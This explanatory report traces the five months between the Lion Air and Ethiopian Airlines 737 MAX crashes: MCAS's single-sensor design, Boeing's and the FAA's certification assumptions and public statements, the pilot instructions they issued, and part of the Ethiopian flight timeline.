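# The five months between the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes

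## The two crashes, the software behind them, and who could ground the fleet

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of the 737, which was first certified in the US in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation safety, certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that in both crashes, false data from one faulty sensor led the same flight-control software to keep pushing the nose down.

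The crashes were 132 days apart. A suspected cause of the first emerged early in that period, but the fleet kept flying until March. Searchers found the flight data recorder on 1 November, according to Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018). On 6 November, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about the suspected fault in response to investigators' findings, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The next day, the FAA issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), which described how a high reading from a single sensor could produce repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain".

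People who study AI risk often place some hope in a warning shot, a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to correct it before something worse happens. Lion Air 610 was a warning shot in an industry with decades of practice at learning from accidents, and the correction still came too late to prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

### From a bad sensor to a dive

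The angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack (AOA). If it grows too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The 737 MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which are vanes that turn with the airflow. The stabilizer, the horizontal tail surface, pivots through about 17 degrees to set the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down balance, so that pilots do not have to push or pull on the control column all the time. Pilots call this adjustment trim. They make it with switches on the control wheel and read the result on a cockpit scale, where zero is fully nose-down.

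Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher than before because the 737 sits low to the ground. As a result, thrust tended to pitch the nose up further at steep angles. In one certification test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken where the rules require a smooth force. Small metal vanes on the wing did not fix this, so Boeing settled on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trims the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading is too high. It operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps (the wing extensions used for takeoff and landing) retracted.

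KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, has enough detail to trace one false activation of MCAS. MCAS runs on one of two flight control computers, which alternate each flight, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft powers up. Each computer uses the angle of attack only from the vane on its own side. If the left vane reads 20 degrees too high, the captain's column shakes even while the flaps are out and MCAS is off, because the stall warning depends on the same vane. The speed and altitude on the captain's display also stop matching the first officer's. Once the flaps are retracted, the false angle exceeds a threshold that varies with the aircraft's speed, and the left computer moves the stabilizer nose-down at a fast rate, by as much as 2.5 degrees.

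The pilot feels the column grow heavy and pulls back. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS is active because the system is meant to trim against a pilot who is pulling up. Pressing the trim switches nose-up still stops MCAS and brings the stabilizer back. Boeing's engineers had assumed that a pilot would trim all the way back to neutral, after which the system could safely start again. So if the angle of attack still reads high five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS trims nose-down again. With a stuck or miscalibrated vane, the angle always reads high. At the largest command, three activations with only small corrections between them would take the stabilizer from a normal setting of about 6 units to near zero.

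Pilots can end the cycle by extending the flaps again or by moving either of two cutout switches. The switches disconnect the electric trim, so the pilots must then turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel. Using the switches is one step in an old checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", and much of the later argument is about whether pilots could be expected to think of it.

In its safety analysis, Boeing graded a false MCAS activation as "Major", below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic", because it assumed a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. KNKT found that this grade exempted MCAS from two stricter analyses that could have revealed its dependence on a single angle-of-attack (AOA) vane. The simulator tests behind the grade never ran MCAS to its 2.5-degree limit, and Boeing had not evaluated how repeated activations would affect a crew. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. An alert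 that the two vanes disagreed should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional AOA display, which Lion Air had not.

### Two flights with the same fault

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing speed and altitude faults since 26 October. On the 28th an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because an American repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it a year earlier. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had carried out the installation test properly.

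On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the control column shook from takeoff and for the next 96 minutes. The captain knew about the new vane from talking to the engineer. He handed control to the first officer, then checked both pilots' displays against the standby instrument and found that his own was wrong. As he reached for a checklist, a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. After three bursts of automatic trim, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on a few minutes later, the nose went down almost at once, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and continued to Jakarta, a decision KNKT called "highly unusual".

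Afterwards the captain entered three instrument warnings in the maintenance log but left out the shaking column and the cutout switches, so engineers in Jakarta worked on the wrong problem. He also filed an electronic safety report that mentioned trim "running to the wrong direction", but the airline's safety department didn't acknowledge it until about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

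The next crew was experienced. The captain had 6,028 flying hours and the first officer 5,174. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous day's trouble. When the flaps first retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from activating for about two and a half minutes, though he could not have known why from his training. The flaps then retracted again, with no recorded remark from either pilot.

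Over the next five minutes MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and the crew countered it each time. The captain held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet by keeping the stabilizer mostly above 5 units. The first officer had meanwhile taken nearly four minutes to find and start the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which could not fix this fault, and air traffic controllers kept issuing new headings. Then the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention the trimming he had been doing. The first officer responded to each activation with short presses of the trim switch, sometimes for a single second, while MCAS ran for up to eight. In less than a minute the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. Even a pull of more than 100 pounds on the column, above the certification limit of 75, was not enough to overcome the nose-down trim.

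The crew that survived the earlier Lion Air flight had a warning about the vane and a third pilot in the cockpit, and even so the captain undid his own remedy once. Their flight therefore doesn't prove that competent pilots could handle the fault without such help. KNKT wrote in its analysis that knowing about the repair "may have helped" that crew, a phrase FlightGlobal quoted, but stated in its findings that this knowledge did help the captain identify the problem. The committee also found real weaknesses in the Lion Air crew that crashed: the first officer's training record showed recurring trouble with aircraft handling, and the two pilots communicated poorly. But if an aircraft's safety depends on its pilots' response, it must be safe with pilots like these too. KNKT confirmed the third pilot's presence only on 21 March 2019, after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to Swaragita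 (2019), in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight*. The public had known since November that the fault had occurred on both Lion Air flights, when Fortune (2018) reported the same false readings on the earlier flight from Bali.

### Who could act

Boeing knew the design best and could write to operators, revise its manuals and design a fix, but it could not deliver a modified aircraft without the FAA's approval. Its bulletin of 6 November, an addition to the pilots' operations manual, drew attention to the existing runaway stabilizer checklist. Such bulletins are guidance from the manufacturer, and airlines are not legally required to follow them.

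An airworthiness directive (AD) is a legal order from a regulator to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA's directive of 7 November gave operators three days to comply, according to *FAA Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), a notice to members from APFA, the flight attendants' union at American Airlines. The directive required a revision of the flight manual but no change to the aircraft. Directives can go further, and the one that replaced it in November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, required airlines to install new flight-control software. A grounding, by contrast, forbids the aircraft to fly. The FAA issued one on 13 March 2019 and lifted it twenty months later, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

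An FAA grounding covers only US airlines and US territory. Any other country's regulator could have closed its own airspace to the MAX in November 2018, and some did so in March 2019 before the FAA acted. In practice, they relied on the FAA because it had certified the aircraft. Indonesia, where the Lion Air crash had just killed 189 people, issued its own directive on 8 November and based it on the FAA's order and Boeing's bulletin. That reliance is reasonable if the certifying authority understands the system, but it is doubtful that the FAA yet did. Its engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, The Columbian reported, citing a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The agency first reviewed the system in detail in January 2019, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

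Airlines could have grounded their own aircraft. Indonesian rules, like those elsewhere, make the operator primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. But airlines cannot audit flight-control software, so they too were relying on Boeing and the FAA.

An international convention gave the accident investigation to KNKT because the crash happened in Indonesia, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* by ATSB, the Australian agency that assisted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Subcommittee Hearing on "Status of the Boeing 737 MAX"* (2019) says the US National Transportation Safety Board also took part, with the FAA and Boeing as its technical advisers. This arrangement is normal because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. KNKT could recommend changes to anyone but had no power to ground any aircraft,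 and its final report took a year.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2018 | Speed and altitude faults first appear on the Lion Air aircraft | KNKT |
| 28 October | An engineer replaces the left AOA sensor; the evening flight has repeated nose-down trim and lands safely | KNKT |
| 29 October | Lion Air 610 crashes, killing 189 | KNKT |
| 1 November | Searchers find the flight data recorder | Australian Aviation |
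| 6 November | Boeing issues its bulletin to pilots | KNKT |
| 7 November | The FAA issues its emergency directive | FAA |
| 8 November | Indonesia's regulator issues a matching directive | KNKT |
| 11 November | Boeing sends 737 customers a message on stall warning and "pitch augmentation" | KNKT |
| 28 November | KNKT publishes its preliminary report | Australian Aviation |
| November–December | The FAA evaluates revised MCAS software in simulators | KNKT |
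| January 2019 | The FAA reviews Boeing's plan for certifying the new software | KNKT |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes, killing 157 | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX | FAA |

### The inquiries and where they stood

Most of what is known about these months comes from a few official inquiries, which had different purposes. KNKT investigates to improve safety and states that it does not assign blame. The nine contributing factors it lists range from Boeing's assumptions about pilots, through the repair shop and the incomplete log entry, to the crew's own performance. They are listed in chronological order, so the list doesn't show which mattered most.

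The House report of September 2020 is openly accusatory. Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it uses phrases such as "regulatory capture" and "grossly insufficient oversight". It also draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and it quotes internal Boeing and FAA documents at length. Those documents are stronger evidence than the report's characterizations of them.

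The inspector general of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, issued separate reports. The first, DOT OIG (2020), was a factual timeline requested by the transportation secretary and several members of Congress, and it made no recommendations. A second followed in February 2021. A third, which AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* summarised, covered the FAA's risk assessments and the timing of the grounding. In a statement in AJOT, Republican leaders on the House committee said the 2020 timeline showed that the FAA had followed its certification process, but on assumptions that now needed another look. The Democratic staff also noted that Boeing and the FAA considered the aircraft compliant, but took that as proof that the system itself was broken.

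Staff for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee ran their own investigation, which began with whistleblowers. They concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. If so, even the most neutral of these accounts may have gaps in what they say about the FAA's own conduct.

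## How Boeing and the FAA explained the first crash

By mid-November 2018, Boeing and the FAA knew in outline how the Lion Air plane had crashed. One angle-of-attack vane had read too high, MCAS had kept trimming the nose down, and the pilots had not stopped it. Boeing and the FAA still had to decide what had gone wrong, and more than one explanation fit the facts.

The crash could be blamed on the aircraft's design or on maintenance and the crew. Boeing had written software that pushed the nose down repeatedly because of one sensor, so a bad vane on any 737 MAX could start the same sequence. The airline had fitted a faulty vane and kept the aircraft in service, and its pilots had not carried out a checklist that had saved another crew the night before. All of these failures contributed to the crash, but the two explanations implied different risks of another. If the design was to blame,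 another crash required only a bad vane and a crew that was slow to understand the problem. If maintenance and the crew were to blame, another crash required a run of bad luck, and a reminder to pilots would make it even less likely.

Inside Boeing, design was already the leading explanation for the crash. The company's Safety Review Board considered the crash in November, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's account of a later securities case. The board found that repeated MCAS activations gave the crew a heavy workload and limited time before the aircraft became unrecoverable. It called this an "airplane safety issue" that required remediation. In mid-November, Boeing's engineers concluded that MCAS needed a redesign but that the fleet could fly in the meantime. The FAA agreed on both points, though it wanted the redesign much sooner.

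KNKT published its preliminary report, including the flight data, in late November, eleven months before its findings on the cause. On 27 November the Seattle Times described the crash as a struggle between the pilots and the aircraft's control system. In a press release that day, Boeing picked out the facts that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance.

### The pilot as the backup

Boeing and the FAA found the crew-and-maintenance explanation acceptable because it matched a principle they had used to certify the aircraft, that the pilot is part of the system. A Boeing official invoked this principle with the American Airlines pilots' union that same day, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which cites a recording. He rejected the charge that MCAS had a single point of failure, arguing that "the function and trained pilot" worked together, so the pilot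 was the backup if the sensor failed.

Counting on pilots to handle a malfunction is defensible, since crews train for engine failures and runaway stabilizers. FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds. But the reasoning can become circular. The FAA's general rule is that no single broken part should cause a catastrophe, and whether a bad vane is catastrophic depends on what the pilots do. Boeing assumed that they would respond in time, so it did not treat a bad vane as catastrophic and considered one vane sufficient. The Lion Air pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and only evidence about how ordinary crews behave could show whether the fault lay with the assumption or the pilots.

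That evidence was thin, and most of it went against the assumption. A joint review by several aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's timing and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react. A 2016 doctoral study at the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later noted that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with the full set of alarms that a faulty vane triggers. By November 2018, two Lion Air crews had faced the fault in flight, and neither had reacted as Boeing's safety analysis required.

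Boeing had built a version of MCAS that depended far less on the pilot. On the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker, MCAS uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors. The system moves the stabilizer once per activation instead of repeatedly, has less power to push the nose down, and stops when the pilot pulls back on the column.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, openly relied on the principle that pilots are the backup. Committee staff interviewed him in December 2019, nine months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. They listed what the FAA had learned after the Lion Air crash: MCAS depended on one sensor, Boeing had redesigned it late without assessing the risk of the change, and a cockpit alert did not work on most of the fleet. They asked whether that raised serious red flags for him. "No, it did not," he answered, because the cockpit's design philosophy relied on "pilot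 intervention and action".

Bahrami thought MCAS needed to change. He called the redesign "the fundamental issue" and said work on it began right after the first accident, but he believed pilots could compensate for the software until the new version was ready. He was not defending his own certification work, since he had spent most of the certification years at an industry trade group and returned to the FAA only in July 2017.

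On 14 February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, and Rick Larsen, the chairman of its aviation subcommittee. According to DeFazio's account at a hearing ten months later, the officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". He may not have recalled the exact wording, but his account fits what Bahrami told the staff.

It described the risk poorly. A repair shop's miscalibration may well be rare, but vanes sit outside the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports in the FAA's own database since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Bloomberg found at least 25 cases in the US, Canada and Europe in which sensor damage had triggered cockpit alerts or an emergency. These counts show that a faulty vane was an ordinary event, but they don't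 give the odds of another MCAS accident, because most such failures would not produce a steady high reading.

### What Boeing already had on file

Six years before the crash, results from Boeing's simulator had contradicted the assumption that pilots would react quickly. In late 2012, two company test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens. One, with good teamwork, dealt with it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should grade the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and June 2018.

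The engineers described the 2012 test as a runaway in a steep turn, while the Lion Air pilots faced bursts of trim separated by pauses. But Boeing said after the crash that an MCAS malfunction would look like a runaway and that pilots would handle it as one. That argument made the 2012 result, which came from a professional test pilot, directly relevant.

Boeing's engineers had also asked about both the false sensor reading and the repeated trimming that occurred on the Lion Air flight. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, a few months after Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, a test pilot found it working against his attempts to trim at low speed. The engineer who had asked about the sensor wanted this investigated, and asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague wrongly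 replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether the repeated trimming was a safety issue. He was told that it probably was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which fairly describes what happened to Lion Air 610.

A meeting on 22 June 2016 ended the discussion with a decision that no redesign was needed. The participants reasoned that a false reading would also set off other systems, such as the stall warning, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing later told Congress that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. The engineers had therefore considered the danger and relied on the pilot to handle it.

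Boeing did know about a fault in the alert for disagreeing vanes. The alert should light when the two vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and on the Lion Air aircraft they differed by about 21. In a 2015 test, Boeing missed the software error that disabled the alert. In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, it discovered that the alert did not work on over 80% of the aircraft. It decided that the fault did not affect safety and put off the repair until 2020, when a new model was due. "I still think we need a bulletin," one employee wrote that October. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

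Boeing argued that the angle-of-attack (AOA) Disagree alert was only supplementary because it did not call for action by the crew. That is true of the pilots, but an alert on the evening flight of 28 October could have pointed the engineers in Jakarta to the angle-of-attack vane before the aircraft flew again.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure tried to find out who had known about each of these. Several people in the table were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

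| Evidence | Who at Boeing knew before the crash | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator test, 2012 | Engineers, test pilots and at least four authorized representatives. The MAX's chief project engineer and its general manager both said they had not known. | Boeing could find no record of sharing it. |
| Emails on faulty data and repeated trimming, 2015–16 | Engineers and test pilots, including an authorized representative who raised both concerns. The chief project engineer did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. | Boeing left the reasoning out of its formal certification records and mentioned the discussion to the FAA in December 2018. |
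| Disagree alert, found faulty in 2017 | Systems engineers, pilots, crew operations specialists and an authorized representative. Boeing says its senior leaders did not know. | Boeing told the FAA only after the crash. |

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without knowing these basic facts about it. Senior people at Boeing may therefore have been sincere when they defended the aircraft in early November. But Boeing had good reason to review its files after the crash, and committee staff found no sign that it gave the FAA the 2012 result even then.

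### Two reviews that found no violation

Boeing did go through the certification. It began a compliance review in late November, Cooley PubCo reports, and on 17 December it gave FAA officials an overview of how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing's slides contained most of the design explanation:

- Boeing had identified false angle-of-attack data as a possible failure but left it out of the formal analysis "per Engineering judgment".
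- It had finished its study of single and multiple failures before the 2016 redesign and had not repeated it. The redesign let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the most it could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.
- Its hazard table still gave the preliminary limits on MCAS's power.
- Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and "deemed [it] no worse than single unintended MCAS activation".

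Boeing concluded that none of this broke the FAA's rules or its own procedures. The last item is surprising because, seven weeks earlier, repeated MCAS activation had brought down an aircraft whose crew had countered one activation after another.

The FAA's own review reached a similar conclusion. In a draft dated 8 February 2019, staff at the Seattle office that oversees Boeing wrote that they had found no noncompliance. They listed "some assumptions used by the Applicant and accepted by the FAA" as opportunities for improvement that did not require corrective action. They also found that some of Boeing's evidence existed only in emails and internal coordination sheets, which could not be traced from the certification documents. Boeing had also recorded the slow test pilot in coordination sheets, though nobody has shown that the FAA saw those sheets. The FAA never finished the review. It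 told the inspector general that managers were still commenting on the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, and the file's metadata shows that an employee opened and printed it the next day.

Neither review was obviously wrong about the rules. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but found that the FAA's guidance was poorly suited to new technology in existing aircraft models.

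An aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe because the rules required more scrutiny of the steps in Boeing's argument than of the assumption behind it. Boeing graded a false activation as "Major" by assuming a pilot response time taken from the FAA's own guidance, which it was entitled to use. The rest of the argument followed from that assumption, but nobody had to check whether real pilots responded that way. A reviewer who asks only whether Boeing took the required steps will accept the same assumption and pass the aircraft again, even after a crash.

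Boeing had a better test in its own design requirements, which stated that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery". It could have checked the Lion Air flight data against that requirement in November 2018. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, made roughly that comparison at a hearing a year later. He testified that when pilots did not trim against MCAS as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into a dive from which the crews could not recover.

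The disagree alert did clearly depart from the approved design. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, wrote in July 2019 that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the design the agency had approved. So under the certification rules, the fault in the alert counted as a violation and MCAS was acceptable, even though Boeing and the FAA both considered the alert inessential.

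### What Boeing told the public

The difference between what Boeing had found internally and what it said publicly later became a legal matter. Boeing's communications staff began drafting a press release in mid-November, just as the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and other senior executives learned of the Safety Review Board's conclusion. Some drafts mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA to speed up a software update for MCAS. By 20 November the share price had fallen more than 11%, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending too much time "playing defense". After reading a draft of the Indonesian preliminary report, he asked for some of its facts to be added to the release and suggested removing the mention of the software redesign.

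The 27 November version did not mention MCAS. Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although its own safety board had decided that month that the aircraft had a safety problem that needed fixing.

Boeing had shown drafts of the release to the FAA and the NTSB before publishing it. A senior NTSB official objected only after publication, telling Boeing that the release was "not appropriate" because it left out some facts and highlighted others to lead readers to the company's conclusion.

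In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) announced that Boeing would pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle charges that they had misled investors. The order also covers statements from April 2019, when Muilenburg denied that anything had slipped through certification. Boeing and Muilenburg neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the charge was negligence, so the settlement doesn't establish that anyone intended to deceive.

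Boeing has a partial defence. Its engineers had concluded that the fleet could keep flying while they changed the software, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing could honestly have told passengers that the aircraft had a known problem and that, until the software was changed, it was relying on pilots to handle it. Instead it called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane", which is a much larger claim.

### How much was still unknown

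There was real support for attributing the crash to the crew and maintenance, and KNKT later counted both among the factors behind it. In the winter of 2018 no authority had formally established the cause, and regulators have good reasons not to announce one while investigators are still working.

At a congressional hearing in December 2019, DeFazio asked Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, whether the agency should have grounded the fleet after the Lion Air crash. Dickson replied that at the time "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was.

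Dickson's written answers after the hearing undercut that. He wrote that after the Lion Air accident, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had sent false information to the flight computer, which had then trimmed the nose down through MCAS. He added that by the time the agency issued its emergency directive, it had determined that the permanent fix would be a design change to address MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats this as a reversal, but in another written answer Dickson said that MCAS's role was still unclear when the directive went out.

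Both answers could be true if "unclear" meant that the FAA could not yet say how much of the blame belonged to MCAS and how much to the mechanics and the crew. But the agency did not need to divide the blame to judge the danger to other flights. Although it did not yet know why the vane had read high or why the pilots had responded as they did, it knew what MCAS would do the next time a vane read high, and had described this in a directive nine days after the crash.

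## The instructions sent to pilots and how they worked in flight

Between 6 and 10 November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent three documents about the fault that had brought down Lion Air 610. Boeing had not yet changed the software, so preventing a second crash depended on pilots understanding those documents and remembering them in an emergency. Ethiopian Airlines had the documents for four months before one of its 737 MAXs crashed.

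### Boeing's bulletin

In bulletin TBC-19 of 6 November, Boeing told pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim during manual flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The trim could run for up to ten seconds at a time and might start again five seconds after pilots released the trim switches. To stop it, they were to carry out the runaway stabilizer checklist and leave both cutout switches at cutout for the rest of the flight, as the Lion Air crew of 28 October had eventually done.

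The bulletin also listed nine signs of a false reading. The stall warning might shake one pilot's control column, the column might become heavy to move, and a red and black bar marking the minimum speed might appear on that pilot's display. Alerts might show that airspeed, altitude or angle of attack readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and a light might show unequal pressure in the system that gives the column its artificial resistance. The autopilot might disconnect or fail to engage.

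Boeing wrote that a crew could see "some or all" of these, but John Cox, a former airline pilot who runs a safety consultancy, criticised it for not describing what it would be like to face them together (Levin, 2020, *After first 737 Max crash, why did Boeing's pilot warning fail*). In the same article, Jeffrey Guzzetti, who once headed the FAA's accident investigation branch, pointed out that the NTSB had already criticised a similar FAA warning to pilots after a 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994.

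Boeing was also not fully open about the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes. It listed the alert with the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed", which implied that the alert came with an optional display. The alert was in fact a standard feature, but it did not work on most of the fleet.

### The FAA's directive

A day later, an FAA emergency directive made most of this advice mandatory by changing two chapters of the flight manual. One change required crews to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of the nine signs was present. The other set out the procedure. Pilots were first to disengage the autopilot and control the nose with the column and the electric trim. If the trim moved when they relaxed the column, they were to use the cutout switches. If the trim still ran, they were to hold the trim wheel and turn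 it by hand.

In a note on the MAX, the FAA added that a false reading could cause nose-down trim in "increments lasting up to 10 seconds", and that the stabilizer trim cutout switches must then stay in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The note did not include Boeing's warning that the trim could restart five seconds after a pilot released the electric trim switches. A pilot who knew only the flight manual could easily think the problem was fixed when the trim paused after a correction.

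The note ended with advice that became very important on the Ethiopian flight. Pilots might at first need more force on the column, and could relieve that force with the electric trim before moving the cutout switches. The FAA worded this as an option, but a crew that cuts the electric trim while the stabilizer is still far nose-down can bring it back only with the hand wheel. The procedure also contained nothing about thrust or airspeed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* notes that the usual runaway stabilizer checklist includes disengaging the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The FAA's text mentioned only the autopilot.

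When the FAA formally published the directive in December, it estimated that revising the manuals for the 45 affected aircraft on the US register would cost $3,825, allowing one hour of work at $85 for each aircraft. The agency called the directive "interim action" and wrote that it might consider further rules if a final action was "later identified", although according to Stephen Dickson, it had already decided on a design change.

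Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's directive required training. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, also ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions on to pilots but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

### The missing name

Neither document named MCAS. The New York Times later reported that the FAA's engineers had included the name in a draft of the directive, but a manager told them to take it out at the last minute. Dickson confirmed the deletion in written answers to Congress, saying that the name appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents and could confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS".

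There is some sense in this, because the cutout switches disconnect the electric trim regardless of what is driving it, so a crew doesn't need to know the cause. Boeing officials made the same argument at a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, saying that the procedure was the same for any trim runaway.

The FAA left MCAS out of the directive because pilots did not know the name. But they would read the directive on the ground, where an unfamiliar name could do little harm. They did not know the name because Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

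Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who spoke for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, told Congress that the directive left pilots without an adequate mental model of MCAS, meaning an understanding of what the system does and will do next. She also found the list of signs too long and too general to identify the fault. A faulty angle-of-attack vane produces most of them whether or not MCAS is acting, and MCAS does not behave like the runaway trim that pilots learn about, because it stops when they trim and then starts again. She considered the lack of mandatory training the directive's worst omission.

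In her earlier testimony, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Endsley (2019) said that automation tends to confuse pilots under three conditions: it acts without their instruction, they have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and it gives them little feedback on what it is doing. MCAS met all three. The directive could easily have closed the gap in pilots' knowledge.

MCAS does not operate while the flaps are extended. A crew that knew this and saw signs of a bad vane just after takeoff could keep MCAS from starting by leaving the flaps extended, as the Lion Air captain had unknowingly done for a time. The FAA's directive did not mention flaps.

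### Boeing's message to airlines

Boeing identified the system as MCAS in a message to all its 737 customers on 10 November (KNKT dates it to the 11th). The message described when MCAS activates, how fast and how far it moves the stabilizer, and that it can repeat. Boeing acknowledged that many airlines had asked for this information. Boeing wrote that the flight control computer used "input data from sensors and other airplane systems", which did not indicate that MCAS relied on a single vane. The message was a technical description for airlines and their support staff, so it gave crews no new procedure and required no training.

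For most pilots and airlines, this was the first they had heard of MCAS. Newspapers reported it within 48 hours, and many emphasized that Boeing had not told pilots. At the union meeting on 27 November, a Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

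The FAA had left MCAS out of the directive to spare pilots an unfamiliar name, but less than a week later they could read about it in the news. The agency still did not add MCAS to the directive, and the version published in December had the same requirements.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines had put the directive into its manuals, and a senior pilot had emailed the warning to crews within two days of Boeing's bulletin, according to records that Levin describes. The captain of flight 302 was Yared Getachew. His first officer, Ahmed Nur Mohammod, was 25 and had flown 361 hours, 56 of them in the MAX. He had been on the MAX for less than 90 days, so he started flying it after the email went out.

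The times below are counted from the sensor's failure, just after liftoff. They come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), except for the last row, which comes from the NTSB. A lower stabilizer figure means more nose-down trim.

| Time (min:sec) | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left vane's reading goes wrong and the captain's column starts shaking | 4.9 to 5.9 |
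| 0:38 | The autopilot engages for 33 seconds | 5.6, then 4.6 |
| 1:01 | The captain asks for the flaps to be retracted | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 1:28 | The captain trims nose-up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 1:36 | MCAS trims nose-down again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 1:44 | The captain trims nose-up | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 1:51 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
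| 1:57 | MCAS sends another command, with no effect | 2.3 |
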